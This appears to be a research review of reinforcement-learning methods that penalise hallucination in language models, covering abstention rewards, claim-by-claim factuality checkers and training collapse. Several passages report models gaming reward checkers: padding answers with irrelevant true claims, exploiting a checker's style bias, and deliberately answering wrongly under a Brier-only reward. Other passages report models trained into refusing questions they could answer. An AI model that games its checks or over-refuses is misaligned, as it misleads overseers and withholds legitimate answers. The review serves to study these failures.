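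They fix this by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Penalties at high thresholds can then overwhelm the rest of the training signal, so they also multiply all the rewards for threshold $t$ by $(1-t)^b$, where $b$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. At a threshold of 90%, the rewards for right and wrong answers start at 1 and −9 and end at 0.1 and −0.9. Scaling every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

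With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model did adjust to the confidence threshold stated in the prompt. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when answering rose from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy is still below the 90% target, so a user can't treat the stated threshold as a guarantee.

### Fine-tuning that makes models invent more

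Some forms of fine-tuning increase hallucination. When Wei and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train Llama on CRAG's reference answers, its rate of wrong answers when answering without documents rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, and its accuracy fell from 32.1% to 24.8%. They attribute this to the many reference answers that were facts the model didn't know. In their account, the model couldn't learn all of these facts from brief training, but it did learn to answer every question. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new facts reduced hallucination at first and later increased it.

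Relabelling the training data can reduce hallucination. For R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". When Qwen answered without documents, fine-tuning on these labels reduced its wrong answers to 11.3%, slightly below TruthRL's 12.9%. But it also reduced right answers to 9.8%, about half of TruthRL's.

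Rewarding general quality can also make factual errors more common. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports that training Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on a language model's ratings of its answers from 0 to 10 raised the share of incorrect claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting the factual error in an answer raised its rating by only 0.1, which suggests that the ratings depended more on detail than on accuracy.

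Training for reasoning may have a similar effect. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions that need long answers. The evidence supported 44.7% of the claims by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 38.3% of those by the reasoning model QwQ-32B, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on maths and code neglected factual accuracy, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

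### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography may contain thirty claims, some right and some invented, and Kalai and colleagues consider degrees of hallucination more natural here than a single mark for right or wrong. VeriScore, a widely used checker, works in degrees:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims that someone could verify.
2. The checker searches the web for evidence on each claim.
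3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

The share of supported claims is the answer's factual precision. Chen and colleagues built a reward from $F$, the number of supported claims, and $T$, the total number:

$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + w_d \ln(1+F) + w_r B$$

The first term is close to the precision, and the second rewards detail. In the third, $B$ is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep answers relevant. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

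The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own most precise answers, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 synthetic questions. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training that samples thousands of answers. A parallel version took less than five seconds but needed 32 high-end GPUs.

The table shows the results for different combinations of terms, averaged over the six question sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

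| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

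Chen and colleagues chose precision and relevance for their main model. It made about half as many unsupported claims as before, and more supported ones. But it still averaged nearly 11 unsupported claims per answer, whereas an invariant would allow none. On biographies, the evidence supported only 47.1% of the model's claims.

### True claims that don't answer the question

The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision but the lowest win rate. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

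A small calculation shows why the precision term encourages this. Suppose an answer has $F$ supported claims out of $T$, and the model considers adding another with a chance $p$ of being supported. The addition raises the expected value of the first term if

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

The answering threshold applies here too, but it now depends on the quality of the answer. If 8 of 10 claims are supported, adding another raises the expected reward when its chance of being supported exceeds 8/11, or 73%. A safe remark about immigration law always meets this threshold, but a specific date in an obscure person's life usually doesn't.

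The relevance term largely solved this problem. With $w_r = 0.1$, an answer that the judge prefers earns as much reward as it would from a ten-point rise in precision, which discourages the model from giving up relevance for small gains. The term worked even though the judge in training was the 8-billion-parameter base model, while a stronger model judged the win rate. But when Chen and colleagues raised the weight on detail to 0.1, the win rate fell below 50% again.

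DPO can also learn to prefer short answers from preference pairs, because removing false claims often makes the more factual answer the shorter one. Chen and colleagues used only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most about 10%. This preserved detail, but the DPO model's win rate was still only 37.8%.

Other designs use similar safeguards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward based on a checklist of facts prepared before training, with added terms for general quality, format and length. The length term penalises long or repetitive answers, so it discourages padding but not overly short answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains the detail and relevance terms in Chen and colleagues' reward as a defence against degenerate solutions such as very short answers.

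### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* removes partial credit. A language model checks the whole answer against retrieved web pages and assigns a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. This is two to four times as fast as checking each claim separately. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training reward | Incorrect claims in long answers | Wrong short answers |
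|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% |

With the all-or-nothing reward, the average number of claims in biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. Different language models checked the answers in training and in testing, so the model probably didn't just learn the quirks of one checker.

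VeriScore training also lowered the model's win rate on a general chat benchmark from 54.7% to 42.2%, while the all-or-nothing reward left it almost unchanged at 53.9%. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* attributes the drop to irrelevant facts and trivially true statements, which Chen and colleagues also observed. But its description of the VeriScore baseline includes no relevance term, so the comparison doesn't show that an all-or-nothing reward is better than Chen and colleagues' full reward.

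An all-or-nothing reward discourages padding, since an extra claim can only add a risk of failure. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 30 claims passes 21% of the time and one with 14 claims passes 49% of the time. The reward therefore favours answers with fewer claims, and in the extreme case an answer that says almost nothing earns full marks.

Short questions have the same problem, because "I don't know" contradicts no document and earns 1, the same as a right answer. This reward alone favours abstaining whenever the model has any doubt, and abstaining on every question would earn the maximum. The trained model still abstained on only 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set about lesser-known subjects. Its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* credits the KL anchor, which makes it easier for the model to keep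 its existing right answers than to replace them. The researchers also stopped training if any benchmark of general ability fell by more than 10%.

If the anchor is too weak, the model can learn to give very short, uninformative answers. In one test, this happened when the anchor's strength was 0.001, but not when it was 0.003. How much detail answers lose therefore depends partly on a setting unrelated to whether they are true.

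The researchers also tried three rewards between VeriScore and their own. One converted the VeriScore result to pass or fail with a 50% threshold, one measured the share of claims that no document contradicted, and one used the checker's rating from 0 to 10. All three made answers less useful. With the second, the model again drifted towards correct but less relevant statements, and with the third it exploited the checker's bias towards certain styles.

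### Contradicted, or merely unsupported?

Checkers also differ in how they treat a claim that the documents don't mention. If the checker looks only for contradictions, an invented detail about an obscure person can pass because no web page discusses it. If it requires support, a true claim fails whenever the search misses the right page, which teaches the model to avoid true but poorly documented facts.

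*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) takes the strict approach. Its checker compares each claim with a Wikipedia article and gives 1 if the article supports it and −1 otherwise. Vague or general claims also get −1, so the model can't increase its reward by making them. A separate judge rates the quality of the whole answer.

However, some vague claims are honest. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. If the model has learned only the season, the second answer is better, and hedging or leaving out a doubtful detail is a reasonable way to express uncertainty. A checker that penalises every general statement would discourage this. It can't distinguish an honest hedge from an evasion by the text alone, because the text doesn't show whether the model could have given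 a correct, more specific answer.

### When the checker is wrong

A checker's mistakes change the point at which answering pays. Suppose it rejects a share $m$ of right answers and accepts a share $f$ of wrong ones, and let $t = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$ be the intended threshold. As long as $m + f$ is less than 1, answering now pays if

$$q > \frac{t - f}{1 - m - f}$$

With a penalty of 1, a checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and makes no other errors lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 37.5%, so the model learns to guess more. A checker that rejects half of all right answers raises the threshold to 100%, so even a certain answer isn't worth giving. Larger penalties require better checkers. At $\lambda = 9$, rejecting one right answer in ten has the same effect.

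When Wei and colleagues graded answers with a simple rule instead of a language model, the trained model abstained on almost everything. It answered 3.6% of CRAG questions wrongly and practically none correctly. This may be because a simple rule can easily reject right answers that use different words from the reference. Wei and colleagues conclude that the quality of the checker matters as much as the design of the reward.

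Researchers disagree about how much a checker's errors usually harm training, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) summarises both positions. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that when up to 20% of the checker's verdicts were wrong, performance stayed within one point of training with a clean checker. Egashira and colleagues (2026) found that systematic errors could slow training, stall it or make it collapse. The difference is plausible because random errors partly cancel over many samples, while a model can learn to exploit consistent ones. Factuality checkers make consistent errors, such as favouring a certain style, so Egashira and colleagues' finding seems more relevant to them.

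*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on medical and scientific questions in which a checker graded each answer against a list of criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the training reward rose sharply, but scores from a panel of stronger models improved much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more capable and more expensive checker, the reward and the panel's scores rose together. This checker still made mistakes, and the panel disagreed with 15% to 28% of its decisions to credit a criterion that the model had previously failed.

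Most such studies can't measure gaming directly because the true score of each output is unknown. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using a task with an exact checker. A model with 4 billion parameters had to give the reasons for a decision under a written policy, and a program could determine which reasons were relevant. The researchers trained the model against deliberately weakened checkers while recording the true score from the exact one. One weakened checker tested only whether the reasons were sufficient, and the model learned to pad its answers with irrelevant reasons. This lowered the true score in every repetition, though the padding wasn't visible in the aggregate F1 score.

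Developers can also train the checker. *Veri-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to label claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. To discourage lucky guesses, it adds a reward for finding the right evidence and makes the reward for a correct label depend on that evidence. A correct label earns half credit if the model has found more than half of the evidence.

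Chen and colleagues did no human checks, which would show how much of the improvement in long answers is real. Such checks are expensive, and the paper cites an estimate of $4 per answer. Testing used a different version of VeriScore than training, but both versions split and verify claims in the same way, so a weakness in that approach could inflate the score in both.

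## When does an error penalty make a model stop answering?

An error penalty can train a model to refuse nearly every question, including questions it would get right. Che and colleagues show that this can happen when most training questions are too hard to be worth answering at the chosen penalty, and when training the model not to answer one question also makes it less likely to answer others. The average reward rises as the model stops answering, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

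### How the reward and the anchor fade together

Che and colleagues separate the decision to answer from the content of the answer. The model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. It answers half the time at $v = 0$ and 0.7% of the time at $v = -5$. A right answer has a reward of 1, a wrong answer has a penalty of $\lambda$, and abstaining has a reward of 0. If the model has a chance $q$ of being right, the average reward for answering is $m = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$, so the expected reward overall is $\sigma(v)\,m$.

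With a KL anchor of strength $\beta$ and a starting value $v_0$, the gradient of the training objective is

$$\frac{dJ}{dv} = \sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,\left[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,\right]$$

Inside the brackets, $m$ is the push from the reward and $\beta(v - v_0)$ is the anchor's pull back towards the starting model. The factor in front of the brackets multiplies both terms and shrinks as answers become rare.

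| Probability of answering | Shared factor |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 |

Suppose a model starts at $v_0 = 2$, where it answers 88% of the time, and answering earns an average reward of −2. With $\beta = 0.01$, the anchor would balance the reward's push only at $v = -198$, where the model effectively never answers. Long before that, both forces become so weak that the model barely moves.

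The KL anchor doesn't prevent this drift, though developers usually expect it to, because it averages over the trained model's outputs, so answers the model has stopped giving add nothing to it. For a model that used to answer 88% of the time, total abstention gives a KL of ln(1/0.12), or 2.1. At $\beta = 0.01$ that is a penalty of 0.02, while continuing to answer at the old rate would reduce the reward by 1.76.

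If the KL penalty were averaged over the starting model's outputs instead (the reverse KL), it would grow without limit as the answer rate approached zero. Che and colleagues calculate that this would keep the answer rate above zero, at a level proportional to $\beta$. An entropy bonus, a common reward for varied outputs, would not help because it weakens at the same rate as the ordinary KL anchor.

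### Three conditions for collapse

In the models that Che and colleagues analyse, the collapse needs all of the following:

- Answering every question loses reward on average, which means that the average chance of being right is below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.
- The questions share a bounded readout. In other words, $v$ depends on a few common parameters and a signal of limited range, so an update on one question changes $v$ for the others.
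- Abstention is an output that the model can choose during training.

For example, with a penalty of 4.5, answering has a positive expected reward only when the model has more than an 82% chance of being right. Suppose that chance is 25% on four-fifths of the questions and 95% on the rest. The expected reward for answering is then −3.1 on a hard question and +0.7 on an easy one. The best policy answers only the easy questions and averages 0.145 per question overall. But if all the questions share one value of $v$, the average push on it is −2.4, and the model stops answering the easy questions too.

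If each question had its own $v$, it would settle at $v_0 + m/\beta$, which is high where answering raises the expected reward and low where it reduces it. A real model can partly tell easy questions from hard ones, so it falls between this case and a single shared $v$. In Che and colleagues' analysis, the model learns this distinction too slowly to stop the shared push on $v$.

Training on hard questions may often satisfy the condition on average reward. AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark, uses a penalty of 1. Che and colleagues report that only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when it launched in 2025. The others gave more wrong answers than right ones, so a penalty on such questions would probably push them towards abstention at first.

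The theory only partly covers ordinary language models. The proof for full text outputs assumes that answers and refusals have separate parameters, and that some parameter raises or lowers the tendency to answer on every question at once. Che and colleagues state that an ordinary Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, meets neither assumption. The collapse is therefore a prediction for these models that only experiments can confirm.

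### Why the training curve looks like progress

A simplified version of the collapse law follows from the gradient. Suppose all the questions share one $v$, answering loses reward, and the anchor is too weak to matter. Let $p$ be the probability of answering and $s$ the training time. When $p$ is small, it changes at a rate of about $m p^2$, so $1/p$ grows by $|m|$ per unit of time. After a while

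$$p \approx \frac{1}{|m|\,s}, \qquad \text{average reward} = p\,m \approx -\frac{1}{s}$$

The average reward is about −0.1 at $s = 10$ and −0.01 at $s = 100$, whatever the size of the penalty. Che and colleagues prove a similar law for their full model, in which the loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/s$ but no faster than $1/(s \log^2 s)$, up to constant factors. In their simulations, anchor strengths from 0.0001 to 0.01 gave almost the same curve.

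When a model learns to stop answering, a developer who watches only the reward sees it climb steadily and level off near zero, the reward for saying nothing. Tracking the share of questions answered would expose the problem, especially on questions the model could answer before training. A reward clearly above zero is also reassuring, since a model that never answers can't get one.

In theory, the collapse isn't permanent, because the model slowly shifts its few remaining answers towards questions that are worth answering. In one simulation with a penalty of 4.5, the average reward became positive after about 11,500 units of training time, but abstaining remained the model's most likely output on every question until at least 30,000 units. With a stronger or weaker signal of which questions it could answer, that recovery had not begun after ten million units.

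### How GRPO erases the penalty weight

As He and colleagues found, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel $\lambda$, and this matters most when answers are rare. Take a group of eight with one wrong answer and seven abstentions. The rewards are $-\lambda$ and seven zeros, so the mean is $-\lambda/8$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,\lambda/8$. The advantage of the wrong answer is

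$$A = \frac{-\lambda + \lambda/8}{\sqrt{7}\,\lambda/8} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$$

for every positive $\lambda$. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets $+\sqrt{7}$. When answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one, the average push on answering is therefore proportional to

$$q\sqrt{7} - (1-q)\sqrt{7} = (2q - 1)\sqrt{7}$$

This is positive when $q$ exceeds 0.5. A developer who sets a penalty of 9 wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above 90%, but training now favours answering whenever it is above 50%. Che and colleagues confirmed the effect by training only the decision to answer, on top of a frozen model. When answers were rare, the training pressure was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

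The threshold moves to 50% only when the answer rate is well below one divided by the group size, which is 12.5% for groups of eight. At an answer rate of 1%, about 96% of the groups of eight with any answer have exactly one. At higher rates, many groups mix right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so the size of the penalty matters again.

If the penalty is 9 and the model gets a question right 70% of the time, training therefore discourages answers to that question while they are common and encourages them once they are rare. Che and colleagues calculate that the answer rate on such questions settles at a level determined by the group size, with larger groups giving lower rates.

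DAPO's filter, which replaces groups whose outputs all get the same reward, doesn't fix the collapse into abstention. Skipping all-abstention groups makes each update larger but requires more sampling, so the expected change to the model per sampled output stays the same.

Restoring the penalty weight is simpler. RLEC, He and colleagues' method for explicit confidence targets, does this by not dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. One wrong answer among seven abstentions then has an advantage of $-7\lambda/8$, and one right answer has $+7/8$. The expected advantage of answering is zero when the probability of being right is $q = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, as intended.

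RLEC's gradual rescaling of the rewards may also reduce the risk of collapse. For a stated threshold $t$, answering a question with a chance of success $q$ earns $(q-t)/(1-t)$ on average before the rescaling and $q-t$ once it is complete. At a 90% threshold, answering a question with a 25% chance of success therefore earns −0.65 on average instead of −6.5, which discourages the model less from answering other questions. The model can still choose to abstain, so the rescaling doesn't rule out a collapse, though He and colleagues' model avoided one.

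### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues looked for the collapse in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions and an error penalty of 4.5. They built a training set in which answering every question would lose reward. The model was right 15% to 35% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and at least 90% of the time on the rest. It had to begin each output with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", which let the researchers read off the exact probability of answering.

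They trained all the weights with a leave-one-out baseline, which subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The distortion in GRPO therefore could not have caused any collapse they found.

The smaller model stopped answering in all three training runs. On 500 held-out questions that it could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from essentially 100% to below 1% within ten updates, and was at most 0.002% by update 8,000. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

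A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL anchor on them. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 100%, so the penalties on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones in the collapsed runs. At the end of those runs, the reward gradient measured on a fixed set of questions was exactly zero, compared with 108 in the control, and the anchor's gradient was below $2 \times 10^{-10}$.

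The 7-billion-parameter model had only one run. It was already more cautious, and when the prompt allowed it to refuse, it answered 51% of the questions it could answer. Its probability of answering collapsed within ten updates, stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000, and then recovered between updates 6,310 and 7,943. The median returned to 100%, but the average reached only 65%, so the model still refused many questions it could answer.

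These are ordinary Transformers, so the collapse can occur outside the class of models that the proof covers. However, both models come from one family, and the researchers chose the questions to produce the collapse. They also did not test refusals in free text, where a model can hedge or change its response partway through.

### Why did TruthRL avoid a collapse?

TruthRL reduced errors with a penalty of 1 and kept many right answers. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same rewards with GRPO and found that they often led to an "abstention trap". When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Every advantage was then zero, so learning stopped.

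Accuracy also dropped early in training with larger batches, but less severely. In the main results, for which three batch sizes were tried, the Llama model abstained on 53.6% of questions and Qwen2.5 7B on 83.0%.

Gao and colleagues looked for the cause by sampling eight responses per question before training. Among the groups of responses that affect abstention, the most common contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstention always has a positive advantage in such a group, which explains the initial push towards it. Che and colleagues' analysis adds a reason why abstention could spread to questions the model can answer, and why it persists.

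The estimator probably doesn't explain the different outcomes. Both groups used GRPO. With a penalty of 1, the intended threshold is already 50%, so dividing by the standard deviation can't change it.

An experiment in *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) narrows the possible causes. It trained the same Llama model with TruthRL's rewards on 656 CRAG questions. It used the same group size, learning rate and anchor strength as Gao and colleagues, and the batch size of 64 at which they saw complete abstention. The model was still answering questions after 20 updates. The two experiments differed mainly in the questions, the length of training and the form of the responses.

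A model's accuracy before training may partly explain whether an error penalty makes it stop answering. Llama initially answered 38.7% of the Natural Questions test set correctly and abstained on 6.0%. Even if it had answered all the skipped questions correctly, its accuracy would have been below 45%, so answering everything would have lost reward on average. On CRAG without documents, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 40% to 56%, depending on how it would have answered the questions it skipped. Che and colleagues likewise suggest that curated questions or retrieved documents may have kept TruthRL out of the range where collapse occurs. Qwen's near-total abstention on MuSiQue after TruthRL training also fits this explanation.

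The length of training matters less if the collapse happens as early as Gao and colleagues describe, although 20 updates are few. The form of the responses could matter more. Gao and colleagues limited answers to 64 tokens with no reasoning, while Pan and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens. A model that reasons first may be better at telling which questions it can answer, which would weaken the link between hard and easy questions. Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time.

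Work on search agents gives clearer evidence that the starting model matters. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions that require several searches. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for a refusal. With a refusal reward of 0.05, answering has the higher expected reward whenever the model has more than a 5% chance of being right, but the trained model refused 99.9% of the time. With no refusal reward, the model trained the same way answered 49.3% of questions correctly.

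When Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of successful searching, refusal rewards from 0.2 to 0.8 led to refusal rates of only 24% to 44%. A model that can't yet search well probably produces many groups containing only failures and refusals. In these groups, even a tiny refusal reward has a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. One refusal among seven wrong answers gets an advantage of +2.65 whether it earns 0.05 or 0.8.

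### Rewards that depend on the question

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, bases the reward for abstaining on the other responses in the group. If at least one is right, a right answer earns 1, while errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, an abstention earns 1 and an error earns −1.

This reward alone would still favour abstention early in training, so KARL trains in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. On those questions, groups with only errors and abstentions have no effect on training, which removes much of the early push towards abstention. The second stage applies the adaptive reward to every question to turn the remaining errors into abstentions.

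| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fixed rewards | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 75% |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 72% |
| Qwen, fixed rewards | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 70% |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 52% |

KARL gave more right answers on Natural Questions than the fixed rewards did, but also more wrong ones. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Llama then scores 26.0 points with KARL and 23.4 with the fixed rewards, while Qwen scores 2.1 with KARL and 6.8 with the fixed rewards. Whether KARL is an improvement therefore depends on the model and on how heavily errors are penalized.

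The reward encourages some of these errors. If a model gets a question right one time in five, a group of eight answers includes at least one right answer 83% of the time. In those groups, KARL scores abstaining as low as a wrong answer, even though the model usually gets the question wrong.

The balance between the stages also matters. When Llama's first stage used only the plain reward, abstentions disappeared, and the second stage did not restore them because the model no longer sampled any for training to reinforce. When the first stage used only the adaptive reward, the share of correct answers fell to 36.0%.

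Zhang and colleagues' method, AWA-RL, instead estimates the model's success rate $p$ on each question before this training begins. The basic reward for refusing is then

$$r = 1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$, which they call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. They treat any $p$ below 0.05 as 0.05. With $\gamma = 1$, answering pays if the model has more than a 50% chance of success. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the point falls to about 25%, which encourages the agent to keep searching.

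AWA-RL also compares the share of refusals in each batch with the share expected from the success rates. It lowers the refusal reward when the model refuses too often and raises it when the model refuses too rarely. If the model collapses into refusal, the refusal reward therefore keeps falling, which a fixed reward would not do.

With $\gamma = 0.2$ and no preliminary fine-tuning, the model avoided the collapse, refusing 24.6% of questions and answering 45.9% correctly. With preliminary fine-tuning, it refused 19.2% and answered 52.9% correctly. With the closest fixed reward, 0.2, it refused 23.9% and answered 48.8% correctly. AWA-RL with preliminary fine-tuning therefore gave about four percentage points more correct answers than the fixed reward, at about the same error rate (28%). Its drawbacks are an extra pass over the training questions and a factor that developers must tune.

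Pan and colleagues' method, TIAR, adjusts the advantage instead of the reward. It adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of every abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of the group's attempted answers that are right. Suppose a group has one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions. GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of +0.38, and TIAR raises it to +0.88. If three answers are right and one is wrong, with the same four abstentions, TIAR lowers the advantage from −0.38 to −0.88.

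The adjustment comes after GRPO's normalisation so that it doesn't change the other outputs' advantages. Raising the reward for abstention from 0 to 0.5 in the harder group would have reduced the correct answer's advantage from 1.89 to 1.26. When Pan and colleagues changed the reward directly, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%.

TIAR provides little protection against collapse. On hard questions it strengthens the incentive to abstain, and once every output in a group is an abstention, it makes no adjustment. Its effect in the tests was also small. It was better than the fixed rewards at identifying questions to refuse on 17 of 31 test sets, and had higher accuracy on 11 of 24. Each result came from a single run of 20 updates, so variation between runs could explain differences this small.

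### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. After training, the developer shows the answer only if $c$ exceeds a chosen threshold, so different uses of the same model can have different thresholds.

The reward for the report is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the model maximises its expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. Che and colleagues use the Brier score:

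$$1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a 70% chance of being right, a report of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, a report of 0.9 earns 0.75 and a report of 0 earns only 0.30. The gradient with respect to $c$ is $2(q-c)$. At $c = 0$ it equals $2q$, so a model that reports no confidence still gets a clear signal to raise it. Training to abstain lacks this signal once the model has stopped answering.

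Used alone as a reward, the Brier score can favor deliberate errors. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average if it tries to answer correctly and reports 30% confidence, but it can earn the full 1 by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correctness, with a weight greater than 1. With their weight of 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average, while the deliberate error still earns 1.

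A proper rule helps only if it always gives the model a signal to correct its confidence. When Che and colleagues gave every report below the threshold the same score in a simulation, the gradient there vanished and the results became as bad or worse at every anchor strength they tried.

They trained both Qwen models this way on the same mix of questions, with the same leave-one-out baseline. For the smaller model, the share of easy questions with confidence above the 82% threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, whereas training to abstain had reduced answers to almost none. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the mean squared error of the confidence reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In the single run of the larger model, 98% of easy questions passed the threshold, accuracy reached 94% and the squared error was 0.05.

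In these tests, a small trained layer computed the confidence from the model's internal state, not from its written output. Che and colleagues did not test whether a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words. They cite evidence that a model's stated confidence tracks its commitment to an answer more closely than whether the answer is correct.

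## How much task performance do the penalties cost?

The measured loss ranges from nothing to about half of a model's accuracy on reasoning problems. The largest losses come mainly from how developers train the model, since other methods enforce similar rules with little or no loss of accuracy. Refusals of harmless requests are harder to avoid.

### The multiplier as a price

The trade-off curve gives the best average task reward that any policy can reach at each permitted violation rate $d$:

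$$V(d) = \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le d$$

The slope of this curve is the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much task reward is lost per unit reduction in the permitted violation rate. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the multiplier was 0.4, so lowering the permitted violation rate by one percentage point reduces reward by 0.004.

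That example has a single prompt, so lowering the violation rate by a given amount always loses the same amount of reward. With many prompts, the loss usually grows as the allowed rate falls. Suppose the gain from breaking the rule is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. The best policy with violation rate $d$ breaks the rule on the prompts where it gains most. This adds $d - d^2/2$ to the average reward, so a small cut in the rate loses reward at $1 - d$ times the size of the cut. Cutting the violation rate from 50% to 40% lowers the average reward by 0.055, while cutting it from 10% to zero lowers it by 0.095.

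The trade-off between compliance and task performance applies only to the best possible policies. A model that falls short of them can improve on both at once, so a study that finds no loss in task performance may have started with a model that had room to improve.

### Sweeping the reward for abstaining

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for "I don't know", $r_{\text{abstain}}$, while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the chance of being right exceeds $(1 + r_{\text{abstain}})/2$. The study used GRPO to train IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The table gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

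| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite (right / wrong / abstained) | Qwen (right / wrong / abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

Each question has four options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. When abstaining earns a reward of −0.5, it is no better than guessing, and neither model abstained.

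The models differ at higher rewards, probably because their initial accuracy differed. When they had to answer every question, the untrained Granite was right 46.8% of the time and the untrained Qwen 67.5%. Granite was therefore below the 50% threshold for a reward of 0, and Che and colleagues predict that a model below the threshold will collapse into abstention. Qwen was still slightly above the threshold for a reward of 0.3.

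For Qwen, raising the reward from −0.25 to 0 avoided 6.3 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 4.3 right ones. Raising it from 0 to 0.3 avoided 16.7 wrong answers and lost 7.7 right ones. The number of right answers lost per wrong answer avoided thus seems to fall from 0.7 to 0.5, although it would normally rise along a trade-off curve. But the test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage has a standard error of up to five points. Raising the reward clearly reduces both wrong and right answers, but these errors are too large to establish the shape of the curve.

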